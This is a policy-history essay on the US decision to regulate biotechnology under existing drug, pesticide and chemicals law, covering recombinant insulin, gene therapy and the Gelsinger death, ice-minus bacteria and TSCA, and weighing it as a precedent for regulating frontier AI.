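# Was regulating genetic engineering under existing law a good precedent for frontier AI?

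## How the United States decided that genetic engineering needed no new law

Genetic engineering is the direct alteration of an organism's hereditary material. In June 1986 the United States government decided to regulate it under existing laws on drugs, foods, pesticides, chemicals and plant pests, and did not ask Congress for a new one. The White House announced the decision in the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology*, which divided the new products among existing agencies. Federal agencies still work under that division. This is an example of an existing-law approach, in which a government regulates a new technology under statutes already in force. The alternative is a dedicated statute, a law passed for one particular technology.

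Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. One such model can write software, advise a patient or search a network for security flaws, so its uses, like those of genetic engineering, fall in areas overseen by many agencies. Anyone who argues that current law already covers these models can cite biotechnology as a case where the same argument won. Whether it is a good precedent depends mostly on what happened afterwards to each kind of biotechnology product. But how officials decided to rely on existing law matters too, because nine years earlier another group of federal officials had reviewed the existing statutes and recommended a new law.

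### A worry that scientists raised themselves

DNA is the long molecule in which cells store hereditary information. In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut a stretch of DNA out of one organism, join it to DNA from another, and put the result into a living cell. The cell copies this joined molecule, called recombinant DNA, whenever it divides. It can also use the added gene, so a bacterium that carries the gene for insulin can make insulin. Breeders had been changing plants and animals for thousands of years, but they could only cross organisms that were able to mate, while recombinant DNA let biologists combine genes from organisms that were not.

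Most laboratories did this work in *Escherichia coli*, a species that also lives in the human gut, and biologists worried that they might accidentally make a harmless strain infectious. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a brief for Congress (Johnson 1982), describes how participants at a 1973 research conference voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences about the danger. The Academy appointed a panel, which recommended a pause in certain experiments, an international meeting on the risks, and guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research.

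About 150 scientists attended the meeting, held in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the California coast. They agreed that most experiments could go ahead under containment that matched each one's estimated hazard, and that the most worrying ones should stay on hold. The containment was partly physical and, according to Time's *Doomsday*, partly biological, using strains of *E. coli* so disabled that they would die almost at once outside the test tube.

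The NIH turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines prohibited some experiments and set safety conditions for others. Because the NIH funds research and does not regulate it, they bound only the work that it paid for, which is still broadly how they operate. Other federal funders soon adopted them. Companies that spent their own money did not have to comply, though Johnson reported that most had chosen to. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) thought this inadequate. In 1976 they petitioned the government to turn the guidelines into regulations that applied to everyone, and to hold a public hearing on whether the research should proceed at all.

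### The first official answer, in 1977

By then the government had convened an interagency committee of about twenty-five departments and agencies, chaired by Donald Fredrickson, the director of the NIH. After a meeting in November 1976, the committee asked a subcommittee of regulators and agency lawyers to find out whether existing statutes could govern all recombinant DNA research in the country, whoever paid for it. Fredrickson (1977), in *An Overview of the Role of NIH and Other Federal Agencies*, wrote that the members wanted such authority to include review of each experiment by a local committee before it began, compliance with the NIH's containment standards, a national register of projects, and enforcement through inspection and sanctions.

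An agency's mandate is the set of subjects and powers that statutes give it. A statutory hook is the legal category, such as "drug" or "plant pest", that something must fit before the agency may regulate it. The lawyers looked for hooks, but each one they tried fell short in some way.

The Occupational Safety and Health Act protects employees but not the self-employed, and it gave inspectors only limited access to many laboratories. The Toxic Substances Control Act looked more promising because it covers chemicals, and the lawyers thought that most recombinant DNA molecules would probably count as chemicals. But the Act exempts small quantities for scientific research from registration, and that exemption covered most of what the committee wanted to regulate. The Hazardous Materials Transportation Act was useful mainly for regulating interstate shipment.

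The remaining option was section 361 of the Public Health Service Act, which the Environmental Defense Fund preferred. It allows rules against the spread of communicable human disease. To rely on it, officials would have had to assume that the research could cause such disease, which was the point in dispute. Even then, the section would not have covered plants, animals or the wider environment.

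Fredrickson (1977), in *Summary Statement*, told a Senate subcommittee on April 6 that the lawyers had found "no single legal authority or combination of authorities" that would clearly reach all research and other uses. The full interagency committee agreed and asked for a new law, under which laboratories would register their projects and the government would license their facilities. It wanted the law to cover production as well as research, because nobody could say reliably where research ended and pilot production began.

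The word "clearly" matters in that finding. A month earlier, Fredrickson had told a National Academy forum that agencies could act under existing statutes, but that their actions would be in "considerable jeopardy of legal challenge". The committee therefore saw some use in the old laws, but feared legal challenges to rules that stretched a statute to cover something its drafters did not have in mind. Fredrickson also granted that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already had clear authority over many commercial uses. The work that no agency had clear authority to regulate was mainly in the laboratory.

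### Why Congress passed nothing

Members of Congress introduced bills that ranged from a total moratorium to a licensing system. The best known was Senator Edward Kennedy's S. 1217. *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, a hostile article in *Reason* magazine, said the bill would create a federal commission to license laboratories, inspect them and fine violators up to $10,000 a day. Four committees held long hearings in 1977. Kennedy's bill and a House bill, H.R. 11192, both cleared full committee, but neither reached the floor.

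One reason is that many scientists had changed their minds. The science journalist Walter Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, noted the irony that people who had first warned of the risks were now fighting the bill's strictest provisions. By then researchers had carried out hundreds of experiments with no sign of harm. Nearly all specialists in infectious disease agreed that K-12, the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli*, could not colonize the human gut and that adding a bit of foreign DNA would not make it a pathogen. The scientists opposing the provisions argued that the original hazards had been conjectural and now looked exaggerated, and that a licensing bureaucracy would slow basic research and delay new medicines for very little gain in safety. Some added that the Public Health Service Act already gave the government enough authority, an early form of the argument that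 prevailed in 1986.

This was a strong argument about K-12, the host in about 80 percent of the experiments. It was weaker for genetic engineering in general because it depended on a microbe that did badly outside the laboratory. It could not settle what might happen when a company released microbes it had designed to survive in a field.

Burke Zimmerman, who worked on the House legislation, gave a more procedural explanation in *The Recombinant DNA Act*. He wrote that Congress, the White House, the NIH and most scientists agreed that the NIH guidelines were sound and should also bind private laboratories. He said the 1977 bills stalled because they contained so many administrative details, each of which attracted amendments, and because vocal scientists equated federal involvement with repression. Zimmerman was defending his own side's bill, so his account deserves some skepticism, but the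 record of the fight over local rules supports it.

That fight concerned preemption, the power of a federal law to override state and city law. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had secured a moratorium on some experiments at Harvard and MIT. The council later let the work resume, Time reported, under standards only slightly stricter than the NIH's. Universities wanted a federal law in large part to keep states and cities from imposing similar restrictions, while environmental groups wanted cities to remain free to set their own rules. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reports that Harvard dropped its support for the House bill when an amendment softened the language on federal standards, and that a committee chairman then asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a replacement.

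Zimmerman proposed a two-year interim bill that would have extended the NIH's containment rules to everyone, with inspections and a $5,000 civil penalty. Fredrickson endorsed it, but it also failed. A 1980 bill would have asked private laboratories only to notify the government of their work, but Congress took no action on it. Meanwhile, the NIH relaxed its guidelines in steps, and by July 1981 it had fully exempted research with K-12, so legislation no longer seemed urgent.

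According to Zimmerman's memo, the administration reconsidered section 361 late in 1977 and concluded that it would "work legally". The interagency committee had said in March that the section lacked the necessary authority. The text had not changed in between, but officials' views of what a statute allows depend partly on what they want to do with it. Officials still rejected using the section, because many considered it a bad precedent that might lead to the regulation of other activities.

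### The reversal of 1984 to 1986

Agencies already regulated vaccines, pesticides and foods made by ordinary breeding and fermentation. When the Reagan administration took up the issue in the spring of 1984, companies were preparing to sell engineered products and to test some of them outdoors. An interagency working group therefore asked whether existing laws were adequate for such products when companies made them with the new techniques, which was a different question from the one asked in 1977.

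The group published a proposal in December 1984 and the final policy in June 1986. It concluded that existing laws were adequate "for the most part". The exception was certain microbes, for which agencies would write additional requirements under powers they already had. The Office of Science and Technology Policy gave two main reasons for relying on existing law. Agencies could use it immediately, which would protect the public and give industry certainty sooner than waiting for legislation. The products also had so many uses, under so many agencies, that no single statute seemed able to cover them all.

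Neither reason was a claim that existing law would always be enough. The policy was written with the expectation that it would evolve, and that changes might come through "administrative or legislative actions". The White House (1986), in a statement that emphasized American competitiveness, called the controls "adequate for the present".

The argument from speed was good in 1986, because Congress had considered legislation for most of a decade without passing any, and products were on their way. The argument from certainty was weaker. The 1977 committee had worried that a rule with a doubtful legal basis would provide certainty only until someone challenged it in court. The variety of products would make it hard for one law to replace the drug, pesticide and food laws, but it is a weaker objection to the 1977 proposal, which would have added common registration and licensing requirements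 without necessarily replacing any of those laws.

The working group also left most of the old gap in research oversight open. Its chart of who would oversee research lists mainly "voluntary review" for contained experiments without federal money, along with permits for plant pests and a few similar organisms. The official answers of 1977 and 1986 therefore contradict each other less than they seem to. In 1977 officials wanted power over every laboratory and could not find it in existing law, while in 1986 they asked mainly about products and releases into the environment, which the statutes covered much more fully.

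### Who received what

The working group assigned each product according to its use. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) acted largely through its Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS). In simplified form, the division looked like this:

| Kind of product | Lead agency in 1986 | Hook in existing law |
|---|---|---|
| Human drugs, vaccines, medical devices | FDA | "drug", "biologic" or "device" |
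| Animal drugs | FDA | "drug" |
| Foods and food additives | FDA, with a USDA inspection service for meat and poultry | "food" or "food additive" |
| Plants and animals | APHIS | "plant pest"; for animals, laws on animal disease |
| Microbes used as pesticides | EPA | "pesticide" |
| Most other engineered microbes | EPA, or APHIS for some farm uses | "chemical substance" or "plant pest" |

Some of these legal categories clearly applied. Insulin is a drug whether it comes from a pig or a bacterium. Others were less obvious, since few people would call a living microbe a chemical substance or a maize plant a pest.

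The Office of Science and Technology Policy favoured product-based regulation, in which the rules depend on what a thing is or does, over process-based regulation, in which they depend on how it was made. Its reason was that similar products should get similar treatment, but the policy mixed the two approaches from the start. APHIS required permits for "regulated articles", which were genetically engineered organisms that contained material from a plant pest. EPA gave its closest attention to microbes with deliberately combined genes from different genera. Both triggers depended on how the organism was made, so a conventionally bred organism with the same trait would not have met either.

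The statutes also differed in when they allowed an agency to act. Under premarket approval, as with new drugs, a developer must show an agency that a product is safe before selling it. Other laws let the company sell first and leave the agency to act once it has evidence of harm. The Toxic Substances Control Act falls in between, since a manufacturer must notify EPA before production but can go ahead unless EPA objects. The 1986 policy promised that all reviews would be "of comparable rigor" and that developers would demonstrate safety to the agency before commercialization. But a White House policy cannot give an agency a power that a statute withholds, so whether an agency could keep that promise for a given product depended on the statute that covered it.

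### A challenge in court, and two updates

The Foundation on Economic Trends, a nonprofit critical of genetic engineering, sued to have the whole policy declared illegal. It argued that the policy defined the organisms needing review so narrowly that dangerous products would escape review, and that the government had skipped the notice, hearing and environmental study required for such a rule. On December 22, 1986, Judge Gesell of the federal district court in Washington dismissed the case. *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Johnson* (Gesell, 1986) held that the policy existed "to guide policymaking, not to regulate". The policy changed no existing regulation and gave agencies no new authority, so the plaintiffs had no concrete injury and the dispute was not ripe for a court to decide.

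The government won on narrow grounds, and Gesell never ruled that the old statutes covered the new products. He observed that none of them had apparently "anticipated fully" the arrival of genetic engineering, and that this had led to confusion and delay among the agencies. Some had adopted the common definitions, others had not, and the worker safety agency was still deciding. "As far as regulation is concerned, each agency is on its own track," he wrote, and critics could raise their objections one agency at a time. The same day, he issued a companion opinion, Gesell (1986), in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas*, a suit that sought to make companies prove they could pay for any harm from engineered pesticides before releasing them. The legal risk that Fredrickson had described in 1977 remained, but it had moved from the policy as a whole to each agency's use of its own statute.

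The White House revised the policy twice. The first revision came out of a dispute with EPA, which had drafted a rule for engineered microbes that White House officials thought would cover more organisms than the risk justified. According to GAO's *Biotechnology* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors, EPA withdrew the draft in February 1989 when it could not get the budget office's support. EPA wrote a new draft to fit the White House's 1990 guidance, but the White House replaced that guidance in February 1992.

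The 1992 guidance (Federal Register, 1992) set out how agencies should use any discretion their statutes left them. They were to consider a product's characteristics and the environment it would enter, and not to treat genetic engineering by itself as a reason for oversight. The National Research Council had supported this approach in a 1989 review, which concluded that engineered organisms are not inherently riskier than others. Agencies were also to intervene only where the reduction in risk was worth more than the cost of achieving it.

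The same document contains the most confident defence of relying on existing law. It argues that no single statute governs chemical engineering, fire or electricity, and that one for biotechnology "would quickly become obsolete" or would hold back innovation. The comparison is partly fair, since a law that tried to anticipate every use of electricity would have become outdated. But old statutes also become outdated, and the guidance expressly gave agencies no authority beyond what those statutes already contained.

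The second revision began under President Obama in 2015 and was completed in January 2017. The proposed version, the White House's *Modernizing the Regulatory System for Biotechnology Products*, said that the system protected health and the environment effectively. It also conceded that uncertainty about which agency had jurisdiction and how long reviews would take had imposed unnecessary costs, and that small companies and university researchers had trouble navigating the system. The revision responded by clarifying each agency's role. The Center for Food Safety, an advocacy group that wanted stricter rules, complained in *2017 Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology Released* (2017) that the government had clarified existing responsibilities and updated nothing. The complaint is correct about the law, since neither revision changed the statutes, although the 1986 framework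 had left room for legislation.

### Five tests of a good precedent

The fact that a policy has lasted forty years is weak evidence that it worked, because Congress may keep a poor policy if it cannot agree on a replacement. The history suggests five better tests.

- Did the law reach the activity? The committee of 1977 could not find a hook for privately funded laboratories, and a hook that fits today's products may miss tomorrow's.
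- How strong were the powers behind the hook? An agency that approves a product before sale is in a very different position from one that must wait for evidence of harm.
- Did the agency's reading of its statute survive in court? The 1986 ruling left this open for every agency.
- Did the arrangement adapt as the technology changed, and did it do so in time to matter?
- What did it cost, both to developers who had to work out which rules applied to them and in the trust of a public that had to rely on the result?

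An agency can do well on one of these by doing badly on another. If it interprets its statute broadly, it may close a gap in regulation but lose the lawsuit that follows, while a narrow interpretation is safe in court but may let unreviewed products reach the market. Strong powers usually mean slower and more expensive reviews, which large companies can bear more easily than small ones, though a weak review can also cost developers money if buyers do not trust it. The balance differed between products because the statutes covering them were so different.

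## Medicines made by genetic engineering under drug law

Medicines are the strongest example of the existing-law approach, partly because they hardly needed the Coordinated Framework. FDA approved the first genetically engineered medicine, human insulin made in bacteria, in October 1982, more than three years before the White House announced the framework. By 1986 the agency mostly had to write down what it was already doing. Gene therapy, which puts genetic material into a patient's cells, was a harder test. Drug law covered it too, but a death in a 1999 trial showed that an agency with strong powers can still lack the information to use them in time.

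### Human insulin

The hormone insulin controls blood sugar, and many people with diabetes have to inject it. For sixty years drug companies extracted it from the pancreases of pigs and cattle. Henry Miller, who was FDA's medical reviewer for the genetically engineered version, recalls in an article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that making eight ounces of purified insulin took more than two tons of pig parts. By the early 1970s the supply of pancreases was falling while the number of patients grew. Genentech, a biotechnology start-up, supplied *E. coli* bacteria that made human insulin, and the drug company Eli Lilly worked out how to grow them in large tanks and purify the product. Lilly began clinical trials in July 1980 and applied to FDA for approval in May 1982.

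The insulin molecule caused little concern because it was identical to the one the body makes. Reviewers worried more about contaminants. FDA's historian, Junod (2007), describes how agency and company scientists worked together to remove bacterial proteins and DNA, and to detect viruses that might infect the fermentation tanks. Lilly used a weakened strain of the kind agreed at Asilomar. It also made the two halves of the insulin molecule in separate fermentations, so that an escaped bacterium could not produce working insulin inside a person or animal. In one double-blind trial, 121 of 243 patients switched from animal insulin to the new product, and three months later those patients needed the same daily dose as before.

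FDA approved the drug in about five months, when its average for new drugs was 30.5 months. Miller attributes the speed to the agency's long experience with insulins and with drugs made by microbes, which led it to treat recombinant DNA as a refinement of familiar methods. He has a stake in the story, and Junod does not name him among the three most active reviewers. But her account supports his main point, that FDA reviewed the drug under its ordinary procedure for new medicines.

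### Why nobody had to stretch the statute

The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a drug mainly by its purpose: to diagnose, treat or prevent disease or to affect the body. The definition does not mention the method of manufacture. In its part of the 1986 policy, published by the Office of Science and Technology Policy, FDA could therefore state that Congress had let it regulate products "regardless of how they are manufactured". FDA proposed no new procedures.

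Drug law also gave FDA strong powers. Before testing a drug on people, a developer must send the agency its animal data, manufacturing details and trial plan, and the trial can begin after thirty days unless the agency objects. To get approval to sell the drug, the developer must then prove that it is safe and that it works for its intended use. FDA also sets manufacturing standards, inspects factories and can halt a trial already under way.

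Several companies did object to filing a full new application for a substance identical to one already on sale. FDA answered that a new production method could change a product in important ways. The first engineered human growth hormone, for example, had an extra amino acid that the natural hormone lacks. A hepatitis B vaccine grown in yeast might contain traces of yeast, while one made from the blood plasma of infected patients carried different risks. According to the National Academies' *Governmental Regulation of Biotechnology*, a report of a 1980s symposium, FDA decided to treat every recombinant drug as new for the time being, though it allowed shorter applications for copies made by identical techniques.

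This complicates the contrast between product-based and process-based regulation. Drug law covered drugs as products, but once a drug was under review, FDA could ask any safety-related question about how it was made, and it asked many. It did not need a separate legal provision for genetic engineering to do so.

Having one agency oversee both the old products and their replacements also helped. In early 1985 FDA received three reports of a fatal brain disease in young people who had taken growth hormone extracted from human cadavers. The agency got the hormone withdrawn by May and sped up its approval of the engineered version, which could not carry the disease. Junod credits this response with preventing many deaths and notes that France, which kept using the cadaver hormone longer, reported 74 cases, compared with 33 in the United States. The comparison is rough, because she does not say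 how many children each country treated. An agency responsible only for biotechnology might have examined the new hormone closely without any power over the more dangerous old one.

The main drawback of drug regulation is delay. Miller says his team was ready to approve insulin after four months, but his supervisor refused because "people will say we rushed it" if anything went wrong. Miller waited until the supervisor went on vacation, then took the file to the division director, who signed it. Officials have reason to fear a bad approval more than a slow one, since the public seldom learns who was harmed by waiting. Miller says a new drug now takes 10 to 12 years and costs more than $2.5 billion on average. But conventional drugs face the same delays and expense, so these are problems with drug law in general more than with applying it to genetic engineering.

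### Applying the same law to gene therapy

Most gene therapies use a disabled virus, called a vector, to carry a working gene into a patient's cells. They alter only non-reproductive cells. Changes to eggs, sperm or embryos, which children would inherit, raise separate legal questions. The 1986 policy covered gene therapy in two sentences, the first of which put it under the same requirements as other biological drugs.

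FDA's *Application of Current Statutory Authorities to Human Somatic Cell Therapy Products* (1993) gave a fuller explanation. It acknowledged that Congress wrote the laws before such treatments existed, but called the laws "sufficiently broad in scope" to cover them. The Public Health Service Act requires a licence for biological products, a category that includes "any virus" used to treat disease. The definition is old enough to name arsphenamine, an early syphilis drug, but a viral vector fits its wording almost exactly. Gene therapies made by chemical synthesis do not fit the definition, but they still count as drugs.

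FDA had to interpret the law more for treatments that used living cells. Doctors had long transplanted bone marrow without seeking the agency's approval. In the notice, FDA left ordinary transplants alone and required a licence when someone had changed the cells' biological characteristics, for instance by multiplying them or altering their genes. It also explained how federal law could cover a treatment made within a single state, since a patient who carried it across a state line would bring it into interstate commerce. FDA extended the law further here than it had for insulin, but both steps stayed fairly close to the law's text.

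FDA kept up with the science mainly through guidance, which it can revise without Congress. It issued technical advice on gene therapy in 1991. By 1998 researchers were using new kinds of vectors and giving them directly to patients, and FDA replaced that advice with its *Guidance for Human Somatic Cell Therapy and Gene Therapy* (1998).

Both FDA and NIH reviewed gene therapy trials. NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met in public and had recommended 113 trials for approval by 1995. As with laboratory research, NIH's rules depended on its funding, whereas FDA's covered every trial. In 1995 an outside panel advised NIH to stop reviewing routine trials, because the work duplicated FDA's and the feared dangers had not appeared. In 1997 NIH dropped the requirement for committee approval. The committee still discussed about one trial in ten, but researchers could enrol patients before the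 discussion.

### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger was an 18-year-old from Arizona with a mild form of ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency, an inherited disorder in which the liver cannot process ammonia properly. Diet and drugs generally controlled it. In September 1999 he joined a trial at the University of Pennsylvania designed to find a safe dose and not expected to help the participants. On September 13 doctors infused a high dose of an engineered virus into the artery that supplied his liver. He died four days later from a massive immune reaction.

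The trial had been through every available review. Steinbrook recounts in *The Gelsinger Case* that the NIH committee approved it in 1995 by 12 votes to 1, with 4 abstentions, after some members questioned enrolling patients with mild disease and infusing the virus directly into the liver's blood supply. The researchers agreed to infuse it into the general bloodstream instead. The FDA later asked them to go back to the liver's blood supply, reasoning that the virus would be less likely to spread elsewhere, and nobody told the committee.

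Investigators then found serious breaches of the rules. Gelsinger's liver was working too poorly on the day of the infusion for him to qualify. The trial should also have stopped before he received anything, because earlier participants had suffered liver damage severe enough that the protocol required a halt. The researchers had not immediately told FDA about that damage, or promptly reported that monkeys had died after much higher doses of the virus. The researchers also had financial interests. James Wilson, who sponsored the trial, and his family together held a 30 percent stake in a company that helped fund it. The university maintained that nobody could have foreseen the death, and monkeys given a dose comparable to Gelsinger's had shown only minor liver effects.

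FDA already had the power to stop the trial, and its rules already required the reports that would have shown that it should, so a lack of legal authority does not explain this failure. FDA depended on the researchers to send those reports.

The problem extended well beyond Pennsylvania. According to Distillations, a history of science magazine, 691 volunteers in gene therapy experiments had died or fallen ill in the seven years before Gelsinger's death, and researchers had reported only 39 of these cases promptly as required. California Healthline's *GENE THERAPY* reported at the time that NIH had never seen the other 652. The treatments did not necessarily cause these deaths and illnesses, because many volunteers were already gravely ill. The 39 cases are also only those reported promptly to NIH, and FDA may have known of some cases that NIH did not.

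The two agencies' legal positions help to explain how that could happen. NIH's *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects in Gene Transfer Research* (2000), by a working group set up after the death, found that FDA could stop a trial but had to keep most of what companies told it confidential, while NIH could discuss problems openly but had no statutory power to stop a trial. Some researchers had also failed to send reports to NIH or had marked them as confidential. A danger discovered in one trial might therefore remain unknown to doctors and patients in another.

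### What changed, and why NIH withdrew

FDA halted the trial as soon as it learned of the death, warned the sponsors of similar trials, and suspended two other studies the next month. In January 2000 it shut down all clinical trials at Wilson's institute. The Justice Department later brought civil claims under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. The university, a partner hospital and Wilson settled in 2005 without admitting wrongdoing. The university paid $517,496, the hospital paid a similar sum, and Wilson accepted restrictions on research with human subjects until 2010.

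FDA and NIH also made better use of their existing powers. They increased inspections, monitored trials more closely and, in 2004, opened a shared database through which researchers could report harm to both agencies. These changes came too late to protect the field's reputation, and Live Science's *A tragic gene therapy death that stalled the field for a decade* (2025) blames years of slow progress on the scepticism that followed.

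The working group disagreed about whether NIH should keep a separate role. Some members thought that a second set of reports confused researchers and did little for patients. Most wanted NIH to keep receiving reports directly, since FDA's confidentiality rules would apply to anything it learned through FDA. All the members agreed that no patient should enter a trial until the NIH committee had finished with it. But NIH eventually accepted the argument about duplication, and in 2019 it stopped reviewing individual gene therapy trials. That was reasonable for safety review, because FDA had the legal power and by then had decades of experience, but it removed a public forum in which outsiders could question a novel trial.

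### Strain on the old law

In January 2026, staff of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which advises Congress, published *The Future of Biotechnology Regulation*, a set of papers that do not necessarily state the Commission's official positions. The paper on medicine finds that FDA's structure "has largely been successful for traditional products" but is increasingly inefficient for new ones such as cell and gene therapies.

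Much of the difficulty comes from the evidence FDA expects, which is usually a large randomized trial. But some inherited diseases affect only a handful of people in the country. The staff want Congress to clarify that other sound trial designs can meet the legal requirement for "substantial evidence" when a large trial is impossible. They also complain that different parts of FDA define key terms differently, that reviewers often lack expertise in gene therapy, and that a company may have to prove the same underlying technology again for each product. Some developers did not know that a trial can legally begin thirty days after notice.

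The Commission is concerned with American competitiveness, and its staff gathered much of their evidence from companies, so the papers focus on delay. But none of their 22 proposals for medicine would replace drug law with a separate statute for biotechnology. Most would have Congress direct or fund FDA to use its present system better. After more than forty years, that is good evidence that drug law was basically suited to these medicines, although it also suggests that guidance alone cannot keep an old statute up to date indefinitely.

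### The features that made the fit good

The law's broad definition of a drug covered engineered medicines, but it would have achieved little without the rule that unapproved drugs stay off the market. When nobody yet knew whether insulin from bacteria was safe, that rule meant Lilly had to show that it was before selling it. If FDA had needed evidence of harm before it could act, patients would have borne the risk while the agency looked for that evidence. The law also applied before the first volunteer received a dose, when it was still easy to stop.

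Medicines are also unusually easy to test. Each has a stated purpose, and most of the harm it can do falls on the people who take it, so a trial can measure both how well it works and how much harm it does. Genetically engineered insulin could even be compared with an older version. The same law is harder to apply to a gene therapy for a very rare disease, because there are few patients and often no comparable treatment.

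FDA also had staff who understood the most similar existing products, and money to pay them. In fiscal year 2024 it received about $3.6 billion from Congress and $3.3 billion in fees from industry. But it could not observe every trial itself, so the effectiveness of its powers depended on the quality of the reports it received and its willingness to check them.

Classifying a product as a drug does not guarantee these conditions. FDA later applied the animal drug provisions of the same Act to genetically engineered animals, and Miller, who thinks the agency handled insulin well, calls the result "a colossal mess".

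## Engineered microbes under pesticide and chemicals law

The bacteria that make insulin stay inside factory tanks. In the early 1980s, scientists also began asking to release engineered bacteria outdoors, where drug law did not apply and nobody could retrieve them. Two statutes came to cover most of these releases. Pesticide law fitted them fairly well. The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), which Congress wrote with asbestos and industrial chemicals in mind, covered them only because EPA decided that a living microbe is a chemical substance.

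### The ice-minus field test

*Pseudomonas syringae*, a bacterium that lives on leaves, makes a protein on which ice crystals form. Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, of the University of California at Berkeley, wanted to spray crops with bacteria altered to be unable to make the protein. They hoped these "ice-minus" bacteria would crowd out the ordinary ones and protect the plants from frost. Similar mutants already occurred in nature, but the scientists expected theirs to be more stable.

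The university took NIH money for recombinant DNA research, so the test needed NIH's approval. NIH had banned outdoor releases in 1976, but from 1978 its director could make exceptions. The agency's advisory committee first backed the proposal seven to five, but the director postponed a decision. The scientists then cut the test from six sites to one. The committee approved the revised proposal 19 to none, and the director agreed in June 1983.

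That September the activist Jeremy Rifkin's Foundation on Economic Trends and several allies sued under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. A district judge stopped the test a week before it was due to begin. The D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals upheld that order in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985).

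The judges objected that NIH had barely considered what might happen if the bacteria spread. The committee's minutes dealt with the subject in one sentence, which stated that few living cells would travel and was taken almost word for word from the scientists' own proposal. The court did not find that the bacteria were dangerous, and it let NIH go on approving other releases if the agency studied each one properly.

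Judge MacKinnon agreed with the result but criticized the Foundation's conduct. He thought the experiment seemed to pose no risk, and he complained that the Foundation had ignored NIH's invitation to comment and then held up the work by suing. The delay was long, but NIH could have avoided much of it by writing a serious assessment of how the bacteria might spread.

### Why a bacterium could be a pesticide

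Advanced Genetic Sciences, an Oakland company that had received material from Lindow's laboratory, wanted to sell ice-minus bacteria as Frostban. It applied to EPA under the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act, the main pesticide law.

That Act defines a pesticide mainly by its purpose, which is to prevent, destroy, repel or reduce a pest, and bacteria can be pests. Frostban was meant to keep frost-causing bacteria off strawberry blossoms by colonizing the blossoms first. That made it a pesticide, even though its target was the unaltered form of the same bacterium. This reading was a little odd, but it did not extend the law far, since farmers had used natural bacteria against insects for decades. EPA later applied the same Act to pesticides that crops make in their own tissues and to some engineered mosquitoes.

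The Act also gave EPA useful powers. Under an interim policy of 1984, a company had to notify the agency before even a small outdoor test of an engineered microbe, and EPA could then demand an experimental use permit. EPA (1985) announced the first two permits in November 1985, after outside scientists and other agencies commented. The company could spray 2,400 strawberry plants on a fifth of an acre, surrounded by 15 metres of bare soil. EPA had examined the question that NIH neglected and concluded that few bacteria would drift off the plot and that they would not displace the natural ones. In March 1986 Gesell held that the permit complied with the pesticide statute.

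By then the company was also in trouble for injecting the bacteria into trees on the roof of its own building before it had a permit. Company officials argued that the bark kept the bacteria from escaping. EPA disagreed because microbes could leak out with the sap and insects could carry them away, according to Synapse's *Frosty plants* (2024), a reprint of a 1986 article. One tree had developed a canker, which the company left out of its permit application. The Christian Science Monitor's *EPA sends biotech industry a warning to obey federal rules* reported that EPA said the company had "knowingly falsified" the application. The agency proposed $20,000 in fines and suspended the permit until the company repeated the tree tests indoors. The Los Angeles Times' *Public Fears Factored Into Gene-Altered Bacteria Tests* later gave the fine as $13,000.

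The suspension hurt the company more than the small fine, as did a ban by Monterey County, where it had planned its test without consulting local officials. The trial, planned for the winter of 1985 to 1986, took place at another site on April 24, 1987, after vandals had uprooted most of the plants. EBSCO's *Genetically Altered Bacteria Are Released into the Environment* describes it as the first release of an engineered organism that EPA had sanctioned. The Scientist's *Release Also Frees Scientist* records that Lindow's own test went ahead at Tulelake five days after the company's trial, without demonstrators.

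A year later, the harms opponents had predicted had not appeared, and the company reported that Frostban prevented frost damage at lower temperatures than ordinary bacteria did. Pesticide law had covered the activity, given EPA real powers and survived a lawsuit. Even so, some industry analysts told the Los Angeles Times that the dispute had scared off investors. Another company, Crop Genetics International, responded by hiring a former head of EPA as an adviser and holding town meetings before its own test.

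### Whether a microbe is a chemical

Many useful microbes, such as those that add nitrogen to soil, break down pollution or make industrial enzymes, are not pesticides, drugs or foods. TSCA was the only statute likely to cover them. It requires companies to notify EPA before they make a new "chemical substance", which it defines as "any organic or inorganic substance of a particular molecular identity". The definition includes combinations of such substances that result from a chemical reaction or occur in nature.

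Schiffbauer (1985), in *Regulating Genetically Engineered Microbial Products Under the Toxic Substances Control Act*, described EPA's argument, published in December 1984, that microbes are "chemical substances" under TSCA. EPA reasoned that DNA is an organic substance with a particular molecular identity, and that a bacterium is a combination of substances that occur in nature or result from chemical reactions. It also argued that Congress meant the definition to be broad. A House committee had written that "basically everything in our environment is composed of chemical substances". EPA added that Congress had passed TSCA to fill the gaps left by other health and environmental laws.

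The main problem with this argument is that it applies equally to animals, since a cow is also a combination of chemicals. EPA's head, Douglas Costle, told a Senate subcommittee in 1977 that if engineered organisms counted, EPA might logically have to include all living things, which he was confident Congress had never intended. Yet that same year the agency stated in the Federal Register that the definition did not exclude life forms. In 1986 EPA announced that it would not apply TSCA to engineered plants and animals, which was a sensible limit but had little basis in the wording of the definition.

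The argument that TSCA covers everything other laws miss was also weaker than it looked. Schiffbauer found that Congress was mostly worried about timing, since older laws let agencies act only after a harmful chemical was in use. That concern supports early review of chemicals, but it does not show that TSCA is that broad.

Schiffbauer still expected EPA to win in court because of two Supreme Court decisions. *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* (1980) had allowed a patent on an oil-eating bacterium, although Congress had not foreseen genetic engineering when it wrote the patent law. *Chevron* (1984) required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Fogleman (1987), in *Regulating Science*, was less sure and warned that the definition might not cover engineered organisms.

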